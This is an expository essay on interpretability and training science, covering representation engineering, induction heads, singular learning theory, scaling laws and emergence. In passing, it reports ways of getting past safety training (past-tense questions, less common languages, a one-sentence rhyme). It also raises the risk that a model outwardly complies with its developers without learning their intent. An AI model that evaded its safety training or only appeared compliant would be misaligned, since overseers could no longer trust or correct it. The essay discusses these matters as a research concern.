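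The choice depends partly on how soon someone needs an answer. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour, and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. Pragmatic methods suit dangers people can already describe and test for, but they are less likely to reveal dangers nobody has thought of. This is the best argument for continuing some of the ambitious work.

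### Patterns for chosen concepts

Representation engineering, the method that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, falls between studying circuits and studying only behaviour. The researcher chooses a concept, such as honesty, and records the model's activity on contrasting examples. In a simple version, the researcher then subtracts the average activity on dishonest examples from the average on honest ones. If two neurons average (3, 1) on honest examples and (1, 2) on dishonest ones, the direction for honesty is (2, −1). The researcher can then measure how far new activity points in that direction, or add some of the direction to the activity and see whether the answers become more honest.

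Hendrycks and Hiscott report that they and others have used such methods to make models more honest, harder to attack and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues compared the activity of several models as they played many characters, and found a direction in that activity that tracks how closely a model keeps to its usual role as a helpful assistant. Pushing activity away from that role made the models more likely to take on other identities, while pushing towards it made them more resistant to prompts designed to draw them out of it.

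These methods take much less work than building an attribution graph, but researchers have to choose the examples carefully. If the dishonest examples are also shorter, the direction may partly measure length. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a pattern that predicts a concept may only be correlated with it, so researchers need to change the activity as well as measure it. Even if the change has the expected effect, they still have to trace the connections to learn how the model produces the pattern and which later steps use it.

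## Language models examined through their training history

A language model has billions of weights, but the program that trains it is short. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Students learn how the code works in an ordinary course, but nobody can say how the weights distinguish a cat from a dog, although anyone can inspect all of them. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, researchers should study how networks learn, and that neuroscientists should study how brains learn.

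Their reason is that some skills can't be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well. Knowledge of the world is probably more like Go. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them. Nobody could work these facts out from a general principle, so a network that knows them has to store them.

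Lillicrap and Kording also reject the comparison between brains and gases. Gas atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and may carry traces of experience going back to the animal's birth. A network's weights also keep the effects of its training, so there is less reason than with a gas to expect a few averages to replace them.

### What the code leaves out

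A short procedure can have an unpredictable result, as rule 30 for cellular automata does. Simon and colleagues say that nothing about the learning process is hidden, since researchers can write down the update rule and record every weight. The difficulty, in their view, is that the network's design, its data and the update rule interact in complex ways that are hard to calculate.

The code also only partly determines what a model learns, since the same program produces a model of English from English text and a model of Chinese from Chinese text. Lillicrap and Kording accept this, and count the data among the things that can't be compressed. Someone who understands the code therefore knows how a network could learn about balloons, but not what text it will produce about them. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes hypothetical researchers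 who know an artificial network's connections, its learning rule and all its training data, but leaves open what it would mean to understand the network.

Their argument is stronger as advice about intervention. Someone with only the weights can do little beyond the task the network already performs, but someone with the learning rule and the objective can change them and train a different network. To find out why a particular network has a particular structure, researchers need checkpoints as well as the code, and preferably experiments in which they change the training and observe the effect.

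### Neurons that respond to one class

Some neurons in image networks respond much more strongly to one class of picture than to others. Researchers hoped to learn from these selective neurons how a network makes its decisions. A common measure of selectivity is

(m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the neuron's average activity for its favourite class and r is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5.

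In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added the average selectivity score to the loss, so that training would discourage or encourage selectivity. Researchers had usually tested selective neurons by removing them from a trained network, which can show whether the network relies on them but not whether it had to learn them.

Leavitt and Morcos raised ResNet18's accuracy on new images from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent by reducing its average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22, so the normal amount of selectivity was harmful. Even at 0.12, accuracy was no worse than in the normal network. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy, eventually to about 25 per cent. In ResNet20, they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy.

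Why do networks learn it, then? Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, measured selectivity throughout the training of a larger network, ResNet-50. In the early and middle layers it rose sharply during the first epoch and fell over the next few, though not to zero. Removing the most selective neurons did more damage in those early epochs than later. Ranadive and colleagues therefore describe the selective neurons in the finished network as vestiges of early training. (The last layers stayed selective, as one would expect in the part of the network that names the class.)

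They also argue that the early burst is essential, because a strong penalty on selectivity from the start of training lowered the network's accuracy, while the same penalty from the second epoch onwards made little difference. This conclusion goes too far, because a weak penalty from the start did no harm in their network and improved ResNet18 in Leavitt and Morcos's work. Strongly *increasing* selectivity in the first few epochs also made the network worse, so the harm may come partly from disturbing the network at a sensitive stage, and not only from the loss of selective neurons. There is better evidence that the leftover selectivity is a vestige, since training can suppress it after the first epoch with almost no loss of accuracy.

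Both studies used image networks, and Ranadive and colleagues warn that language models may differ. In language models, the induction head is the best-studied example of a structure that forms during training.

### Induction heads and learning from a prompt

An induction head continues repeated sequences. If a passage contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, the head makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word. An attention head in an earlier layer has marked each position with the token before it, and the induction head uses these marks to find the position after the first "Mrs".

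Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured this ability as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. Across 34 transformers, the difference was below 0.15 at first and rose to about 0.4 after the models had read between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At 0.4, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times higher at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same period. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" earlier in the passage.

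Induction heads and in-context learning might appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues tested the link by changing the models' design. An induction head normally needs two layers, and one-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning. The new design let each attention head search for a token using information about the token before it, so one layer was enough. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and larger models did so earlier than before. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models also eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

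Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for large models was only a correlation, in some cases from 15 checkpoints. They also warned that the score could stay at 0.4 while the mechanism behind it changed.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found evidence of such a change. They gave 12 models prompts with ten examples of a task, followed by a new case to complete, and compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose activity represents the task. Adding this activity to a model as it processes a prompt with scrambled examples can make it perform the task anyway.

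Removing function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, as long as the strongest function vector heads were kept. Earlier experiments probably overstated the importance of induction heads because some heads perform both functions.

The two studies also measured different things. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads still mattered more than function vector heads in most of the larger models, though the gap narrowed as model size increased. A mechanism can help a model predict ordinary text without being important for learning a task from ten examples, so "in-context learning" is too broad a name for what either study measured.

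### Whether one stage needs another

Yin and Steinhardt also looked at checkpoints of seven models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function vector heads began as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one.

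A stage that usually comes early in training may not be necessary for what follows. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes an experiment in which training ignored the loss on any token that an induction head could have predicted. With less training signal for copying, the models developed fewer and weaker induction heads. They could still learn tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt, without the usual sudden change. Some induction heads remained, so the experiment does not show that models can do without them entirely, but it weakens the idea that they are a required step.

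A similar experiment on grammar had the opposite result. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2024), Angelica Chen and colleagues studied models that learn to fill in missing words. Partway through training, some attention heads suddenly begin to connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the models become much better at grammar. Chen and colleagues changed the loss to discourage or encourage this pattern of attention. When they suppressed it, the models did not develop the same command of grammar, so here the earlier structure does seem necessary. However, the models improved when the pattern was suppressed for only a short time, which suggests that it competes with other useful things a model could learn.

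In both cases, the checkpoints show a structure forming abruptly and an ability following. Researchers could tell the cases apart only by intervening in the training.

Theorists have also begun to predict when induction heads form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer on a minimal task. In this setting, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes it take about four times as long. Nobody has a comparable formula for a commercial model.

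### Developmental interpretability

In all of these studies, researchers already knew which structure to look for. Developmental interpretability aims to detect stages of training without that knowledge. Much of it relies on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to explain how models such as neural networks generalise.

The main quantity in this work is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how precisely the weights have to be set to keep the loss near a minimum. If a network has one weight, w, and its loss is w², then w must lie between −0.01 and 0.01 to keep the loss below 0.0001. If the loss is w⁴ instead, w can lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The width of the permitted range is proportional to the tolerated loss raised to the power λ, where λ is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. A lower λ means a flatter minimum and, in this theory,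 a simpler solution.

For n training examples, the theory gives each solution an approximate cost of

nℓ + λ log n

where ℓ is the solution's average loss. In Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, a solution with a lower cost is more probable. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 20, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 30. With 1,000 examples, the accurate solution saves 10 on the first term but costs 69 more on the second, so the simple one wins. With 100,000 examples it saves 1,000 and costs 115 more, so the accurate one wins. The preference switches at about 9,100 examples.

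Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues warn that training may settle on a simpler rule that only mostly fits the training data, even if the intended behaviour fits it best. For example, a model might comply with its developers' wishes on nearly all training examples without having learned what they meant. As with the clock and pizza networks, tests on similar data will not reveal which of two equally accurate computations a model has learned.

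The formula is a theorem about Bayesian inference, but real networks learn by gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this difference and offer some evidence that the two behave alike. In 2025, Liam Carroll and colleagues studied transformers that learn to fit straight-line relationships from examples in a prompt. The networks first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to a memorised one with a higher λ. The network that grokked modular addition went the other way, from memorising to a general rule. Whether simplicity in this sense favours memorising or generalising therefore depends on the task, the amount of data and training pressures such as weight decay.

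Small language models also go through recognisable stages. They first learn which token tends to follow which, then longer phrases, and later induction and the matching of nested brackets. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), George Wang and colleagues estimated how strongly the parts of a small model respond to different tokens in the data, and drew a map with similar tokens close together. During training, the map developed a stable shape that the researchers compare to an animal's body plan. One region corresponded to the induction heads, and another, unexpected region involved counting spaces. Such maps can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so they are better for suggesting where a mechanism might be than for proving that it exists.

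### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues argue that AI researchers too often treat a model as a finished object and repair its faults afterwards. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI responded by secretly adding words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model's bias remained. They think it is better to ask why the model developed the bias.

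They propose to judge progress by three abilities, each harder than the last.

| Ability | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Forecasting a property of a model before training ends, or before it begins | Developers can forecast the average loss from scaling laws, but not which passages a model will memorise |
| Intervene | Changing course during training | Changing the data before a model memorises private text |
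| Design | Choosing properties in advance and training a model that has them | Nobody can yet make an image model draw women in each profession at the real rate |

The last example is harder than it sounds, because training a model on pictures with the desired proportion of women does not produce that proportion in its output.

Biderman and colleagues do not treat these abilities as enough for understanding. Someone could fit a curve to past training runs and predict the next one without knowing why the curve holds, just as the warranty clerk could forecast stalled cars.

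Memorisation is one of the more encouraging examples. Researchers predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text it saw late in training. The first experiments found that order made no difference, but later ones with better methods confirmed the prediction. Partly trained checkpoints of a large model also predict what it will finally memorise better than fully trained smaller models do. This is a practical reason to keep a record of training, though the forecasts are still not good enough to identify individual passages.

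### Objections to studying training

Some engineers see no need for a theory, since models keep improving through trial and error. Biderman and colleagues reply that such improvements often fail to work on a new model or at a larger scale. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare the situation to steam engines, which people built before they understood thermodynamics. Fatal accidents increased as pressures rose, and engineers needed the theory to make the engines safe. The comparison is a good argument for having a theory but a weak one for starting with history, because thermodynamics describes an engine with aggregate variables, without reference to how it was built.

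Others doubt that a theory is possible, because networks are too complicated and training is partly random. Biderman and colleagues answer that partial regularities are already useful, and that genetics and thermodynamics deal successfully with random processes. They also reject leaving the research to AI systems that produce better models without explaining them, since people would then have a second black box.

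Urgency is a more serious objection. A company that discovers a dangerous behaviour in a model already in use has to respond before anyone can explain its origin. Retraining a large model to test an explanation is also extremely expensive. Biderman and colleagues accept the need for quick repairs and present the study of training as a supplement. Their evidence that repairs are fragile is stronger than their evidence that training can replace them. For example, people have got past safety training by asking a question in the past tense or in a less common language. But developers can't yet design most of the properties that matter for safety into a model from the start.

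### Seeds, missing records and present function

A history based on one training run may describe something that happened only because of the random starting weights. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which the layers that matter most for distinguishing a word's meanings varied with the random seed. In other experiments, models with different seeds fell into groups that generalised differently. Researchers studying modular addition have dealt with this by training many small models, but almost nobody can afford to repeat the training run of the largest language models.

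Most outsiders can't study even the original training run. Yin and Steinhardt traced development only in the Pythia models, whose developers published checkpoints and training data for this purpose. They also studied GPT-2 and Llama 2, but OpenAI and Meta released the final weights of those models and not the earlier checkpoints. Companies also keep the training data of their leading models secret, so outside researchers can't find out which examples led to a behaviour. Even for Pythia, Yin and Steinhardt used eight checkpoints from 143,000 steps, so they would have missed any structure that formed and disappeared between two of them.

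A complete record of training would still not show what a part does now, just as a surgeon could not learn what the laryngeal nerve does in a patient from the gill arches of a fish. Many function vector heads began as induction heads, so someone who classified them by their origin would wrongly expect them to copy text. Yin and Steinhardt learned what those heads contribute to a finished model by removing them.

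## Language models examined through aggregate laws

Developers can forecast a large language model's average loss before they train it, without examining any weights or checkpoints. They train a series of small models, fit a formula called a scaling law to the results, and extend it to the size they want.

### The form of a scaling law

The best-known version comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained over 400 models in 2022 to find out how to divide a computing budget between size and data:

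L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the average loss on the next token.
- N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the irreducible term, the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. Many words could follow "She opened the".
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these terms shrink.

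Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 of the original runs. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Hoffmann's team also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, for which these constants give

L = 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

A loss of 1.97 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14 per cent (e^−1.97). A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would need about 100 times the computing power and have a loss of 1.89, which corresponds to a probability of about 15 per cent. If the formula holds, no model could exceed about 16 per cent on this text.

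The original constants give Chinchilla a similar loss, 1.92. But they imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per weight, while the refitted ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann's team used. Besiroglu and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from the position and colour of each dot on a published chart. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The program had also produced error bars so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. A formula can therefore predict the loss fairly well and still be a poor guide to dividing a computing budget between weights and tokens, because the best division depends on how fast each term falls.

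### How well the laws forecast loss

*Meta Models* (2026) compares forecasts for Delphi, a set of models trained with one recipe. Each forecast was based on 81 smaller runs and predicted the loss of seven larger ones, the largest of which took 333 times as much computing as the largest of the 81. The Delphi team's own forecast was off by 0.018 on average. An ordinary fit of the Chinchilla formula was off by 0.149, which is more than the gain from 100 times the computing power in the example above, though the two losses were measured on different text.

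Some of the error comes from adding the model-size and data terms. Adding them implies that extra data helps a small model as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that larger models gain more from extra data. Their formula raises the sum of the two terms to a fitted power k: L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k. The table gives average errors on their own training runs.

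| Forecast | Chinchilla formula | Formula with k |
|---|---|---|
| Within the range of the fitted runs | 0.81% | 0.33% |
| Larger models and more data than any fitted run | 5.17% | 0.70% |
| The same, fitted only to the cheapest runs | 14.63% | 1.15% |

On a second set of runs, published by another group, the new formula was again more accurate within the fitted range. For the models furthest outside that range, it was only slightly more accurate, with an error of 2.31 per cent compared with 2.46 per cent.

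More flexible formulas don't always forecast better. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits formulas with two, three and five constants to the loss of small models from the Pythia family. The five-constant formula fitted the small models best, but the three-constant formula best predicted the loss of larger models. The two-constant formula has no irreducible term, and it underestimated the loss of the 12-billion-weight model by 0.50.

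### Forecasting particular abilities

Average loss is a much less reliable guide to whether a language model can do a particular task, which is what most users care about. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend as loss fell in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks improve steadily with scale, some level off and some get worse. Across 66 tasks, forecasts of a model's accuracy from standard S-shaped curves were off by 3.56 percentage points on average, compared with 1.99 for a neural network trained to make such forecasts.

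Predictions with errors this small are useful. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) also predicts benchmark accuracy to within three points on average, for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing as those in the fit. But the fit excludes every run that scored less than five points above chance, and such runs are the only evidence available to a developer who wants to predict when a model will first be able to do something.

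One way around this is to make the test easier. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives models hints of different strengths and finds that accuracy varies predictably with hint strength and model size. It then uses this relationship to forecast how accurate larger models will be without hints.

Researchers can also predict accuracy from the loss instead of from size and data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes work by Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with the same loss have similar abilities even if they differ in size, design or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), as long as they learned from the same data. Given the loss, most other facts about a model are approximately irrelevant to its benchmark scores. But developers often change their data, so Lucas's warning about new policies applies here too, and a relation fitted under one training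 recipe may not hold under the next.

### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 got almost no three-digit sums right until they reached about 13 billion weights, and then improved sharply.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that most of these jumps result from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the model's expected score is p¹⁰.

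| Accuracy per token | Share of perfect answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

The left-hand column rises steadily, while the right-hand column stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer's team gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, the jump largely disappeared. They found that over 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. They also produced jumps in image networks by choosing a strict enough score.

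This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter, because someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with a single wrong digit. The all-or-nothing score is also still hard to forecast. A forecaster who expects 90 per cent accuracy per token when the truth is 93 per cent will predict that 35 per cent of ten-token answers are perfect, instead of 48 per cent.

Some jumps also remain when scores give partial credit. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models scored this way stayed at chance level until their loss fell below a certain value. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes from this and later work that a careful choice of score removes some of the irregularity but not all of it. Random variation between training runs may account for part of the rest. The split between random seeds that Biderman and colleagues describe occurs near the point where an ability appears,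 so one training run at each size could show a jump where the average over many runs would rise gradually.

### Breakthroughs under a smooth curve

A smooth average can also hide sudden changes. If a model learns 1,000 equally important skills, each in an instant but at different times, its average loss falls in 1,000 tiny steps that look like a smooth curve. Eric Michaud and colleagues used this idea to explain why scaling laws are power laws. Suppose the need for the k-th most useful skill is proportional to k^−1.35, and a model learns the most useful skills first. After n skills, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to n^−0.35. If the number of skills a model can learn is proportional to its size, this exponent matches the one for N in the refitted formula.

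Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such changes during training. They divided each change in loss by example and by direction of movement in the space of weights. A direction's contribution is roughly the slope of the loss along it times the distance the weights moved, though the actual method adds a correction for curvature. If the weights move 0.1 along a direction where the loss on one example has slope −2, and 0.05 along another where it has slope 3, the contributions are −0.20 and +0.15. The loss on that example falls by only 0.05, although both contributions are much larger. They then grouped examples whose contributions changed at similar times.

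They first tried this on a network with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer, but digits that needed a carry made up at most 51 per cent of any group. With the new method, the highest share was 97 per cent. About a third of the new method's groups also had a breakthrough after the overall loss had levelled off, whereas none of the groups based on ordinary loss did. In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, some groups corresponded to points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

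These breakthroughs occur within one training run, so they don't settle the dispute about jumps between models of different sizes. They also may not be jumps in what the model can do, because the ordinary loss on the same examples often stayed smooth. They are better evidence that loss is a poor record of what a network is learning. Kangaslahti and colleagues have tested only small models, and their method needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute.

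### Learning mechanics

Physicists found many aggregate laws by experiment and derived them later. Simon and colleagues expect the same of neural networks, and call the general theory of training they hope for "learning mechanics". They offer five lines of evidence that it is beginning to form:

- Some simplified networks can be solved exactly. Without the nonlinear step in each unit, mathematicians can often calculate the whole course of training, and such networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first.
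- Very large networks are simpler to describe. If the width of a network (the number of units in each layer) goes to infinity, theorists can follow the population of units and ignore individual ones. Many suspect that real networks are approximations to infinite ones, but nobody has proved it.
- Some aggregate quantities obey simple laws. Scaling laws are one example. Another concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction. With a step size of η, gradient descent overshoots by more and more if the curvature exceeds 2/η. In networks that use all their data at every step, sharpness typically rises to about this limit and stays there. For a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200.
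- Researchers can work out the effects of many hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the step size.
- Different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different designs can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. How similar their internal activity looks depends on the measure of similarity.

The programme's clearest practical success has been in choosing hyperparameters. The best step size for a small network is normally too large for a wide one. A unit in a wide network adds up inputs from many others, so if all its weights change together, the effects add up. A theory of infinitely wide networks shows how to compensate. In one common version, the step size for the middle layers is inversely proportional to width. A developer who finds the best step size for these layers at a width of 256 can divide it by 32 for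 a width of 8,192, instead of running expensive trials on the large model. The result is close to the best setting, although the theory doesn't fully explain why this works at ordinary widths.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reliably calculate the exponents of scaling laws in advance from the data and the design of a network. Michaud explains one exponent in terms of another, but why the need for skills falls off as k^−1.35 is still unexplained. Physicists can calculate β for the three-dimensional Ising model and find nearly the same value in real fluids, whereas researchers still have to fit the exponents for language models to each set of training runs.

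Simon and colleagues also divide the study of networks into a physics, a biology and a psychology, and consider all three necessary. The physics is learning mechanics, the biology is mechanistic interpretability, with its features and circuits, and the psychology is the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals. They see the physics as furthest from the psychology. This division is sensible, but it means even a successful learning mechanics might not explain why a model deceives someone.

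### When a few variables are enough

An aggregate theory of training needs a set of variables whose future values depend only on their present ones. Mathematicians call such variables closed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, state the condition exactly: if two settings of the weights give the same values of the aggregate variables, those variables must also be changing at the same rate in both. Israeli and Goldenfeld required much the same of their coarse cellular automata.

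Their simplest example is a network with two weights, a and w, whose output is u = aw. Training should bring the output to 2, and the loss is ½(u − 2)². With a = 1 and w = 1 the output is 1, and with a = 2 and w = ½ it is also 1. But under gradient descent with very small steps, the output changes at a rate of (2 − u)(a² + w²), which is 2 in the first network and 4.25 in the second. Someone who knows only the output therefore can't predict how training will continue. Adding a second variable, K = a² + w², makes the description closed:

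du/dt = K(2 − u)

dK/dt = 4u(2 − u)

The new description is exact, but it has two variables for two weights, so it saves nothing.

In Wang and colleagues' larger example, 15 averages replace 720 adjustable numbers. The network has 240 hidden units with three adjustable numbers each, and it learns the correct outputs for three inputs. Each unit replaces negative numbers with zero, so it is active for some inputs and inactive for others. Wang and colleagues group the units that are active for the same inputs and keep five averages for each group, such as the average product of a unit's input and output weights. The 15 averages from the three groups predicted the outputs throughout the test to within about 10⁻¹³. The same equations hold for any number of units.

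The result holds only if every step uses all the data, the steps are very small, and no unit switches on or off for any of the three inputs during the period studied. The saving also depends on having few groups. If each of the 240 units had its own group, there would be 1,200 averages, more than the 720 weights.

The 15 numbers also predict outputs for only the three training inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of these networks, an exact description of the output for every possible input needs at least two thirds as many variables as weights, or 480 here. They do not claim that five averages are enough for units with smooth response curves, which many language models use. For a language model, then, the useful question is whether some small set of variables is approximately closed for a particular outcome. Nobody has yet found a set that describes training in such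 detail.

### Conserved quantities, timescales and parts

A few variables can describe a gas because collisions conserve some totals and quickly scramble everything else, and because its molecules are interchangeable. Neural networks have rough counterparts to each of these properties, but none of them simplifies the description of a network in the same way.

Some networks have conserved quantities. In the example with two weights, a² − w² never changes if the steps are very small. It stays at 0 in the first network and 3.75 in the second while the output moves to 2. More complicated networks have similar quantities, which result from symmetries. For example, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's can leave the output unchanged. Real training conserves these quantities only approximately. With a step size of 0.1, the first step reduces 3.75 to about 3.71, and weight decay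 reduces it further.

The more important difference from a gas is that we can infer little from these quantities about what a network has learned. In the same example, a² − w² stays the same during training whether the correct output is 2 or 200. The network learns through changes to its weights that leave the conserved quantities fixed.

Training has some separation of timescales. When sharpness reaches its limit, the weights oscillate rapidly in a few directions while drifting slowly in others. Simon and colleagues describe work that averages over the oscillations and accurately predicts the drift for several training methods, as long as each step uses all the data. But unlike a gas, training has no single wide gap between fast and slow changes. If Michaud is right about skills, a model learns common ones early and progressively rarer ones later, with no natural dividing point. In this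 respect a network resembles turbulent flow, which has eddies of every size, more than smooth flow in a pipe.

Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged, which is why a theory of wide networks can describe a population of units. But randomly shuffling the individual weights within each layer of a trained language model would make it produce nonsense, even though the average, spread and every other statistic of the weights' sizes would stay the same. Rearranging the molecules in a small region of air, by contrast, has no effect on the flow.

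The analogy with flow through a pipe therefore works best for average loss under a fixed training recipe. That loss can be largely predicted from model size and the amount of data, much as flow can be predicted from pressure and viscosity. The analogy works much worse for a model's reply to a particular prompt, because that depends on how the weights are arranged.

### A failure triggered by one sentence

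*Interpretability through two lenses* argues for the physical approach and expresses the hope of finding something like a second law of thermodynamics for language models. One reader objected that a one-sentence rhyme can sometimes get a model past its safety training. A variable that averages over millions of weights does not register such a failure, so a developer could monitor it closely and still miss the event that matters. The reader added that a variable is valuable only if people can steer it predictably and with little effort.

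Rare failures also barely change average loss. Suppose a model fails badly on one prompt in a million, and its loss on that prompt is 10 higher than it should be. This raises the average by 0.00001, far less than the error of 0.018 in even the Delphi team's good forecast. But if people send the model a billion prompts a day, it fails badly 1,000 times a day.

The essay's author replied that features and circuits are useful too, and that the hoped-for law would be a general guide, like the rule that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. This reply concedes most of the objection. A stronger reply is to choose a different aggregate. A developer can measure how often attempts to get round the safety training succeed, and try to forecast how that rate changes with model size or the number of attempts. Like the clerk with the warranty records, the developer would know roughly how many failures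 to expect but not which sentences will cause them. The forecast would also hold only for attacks like those in the sample, and attackers look for new methods as soon as the old ones stop working.
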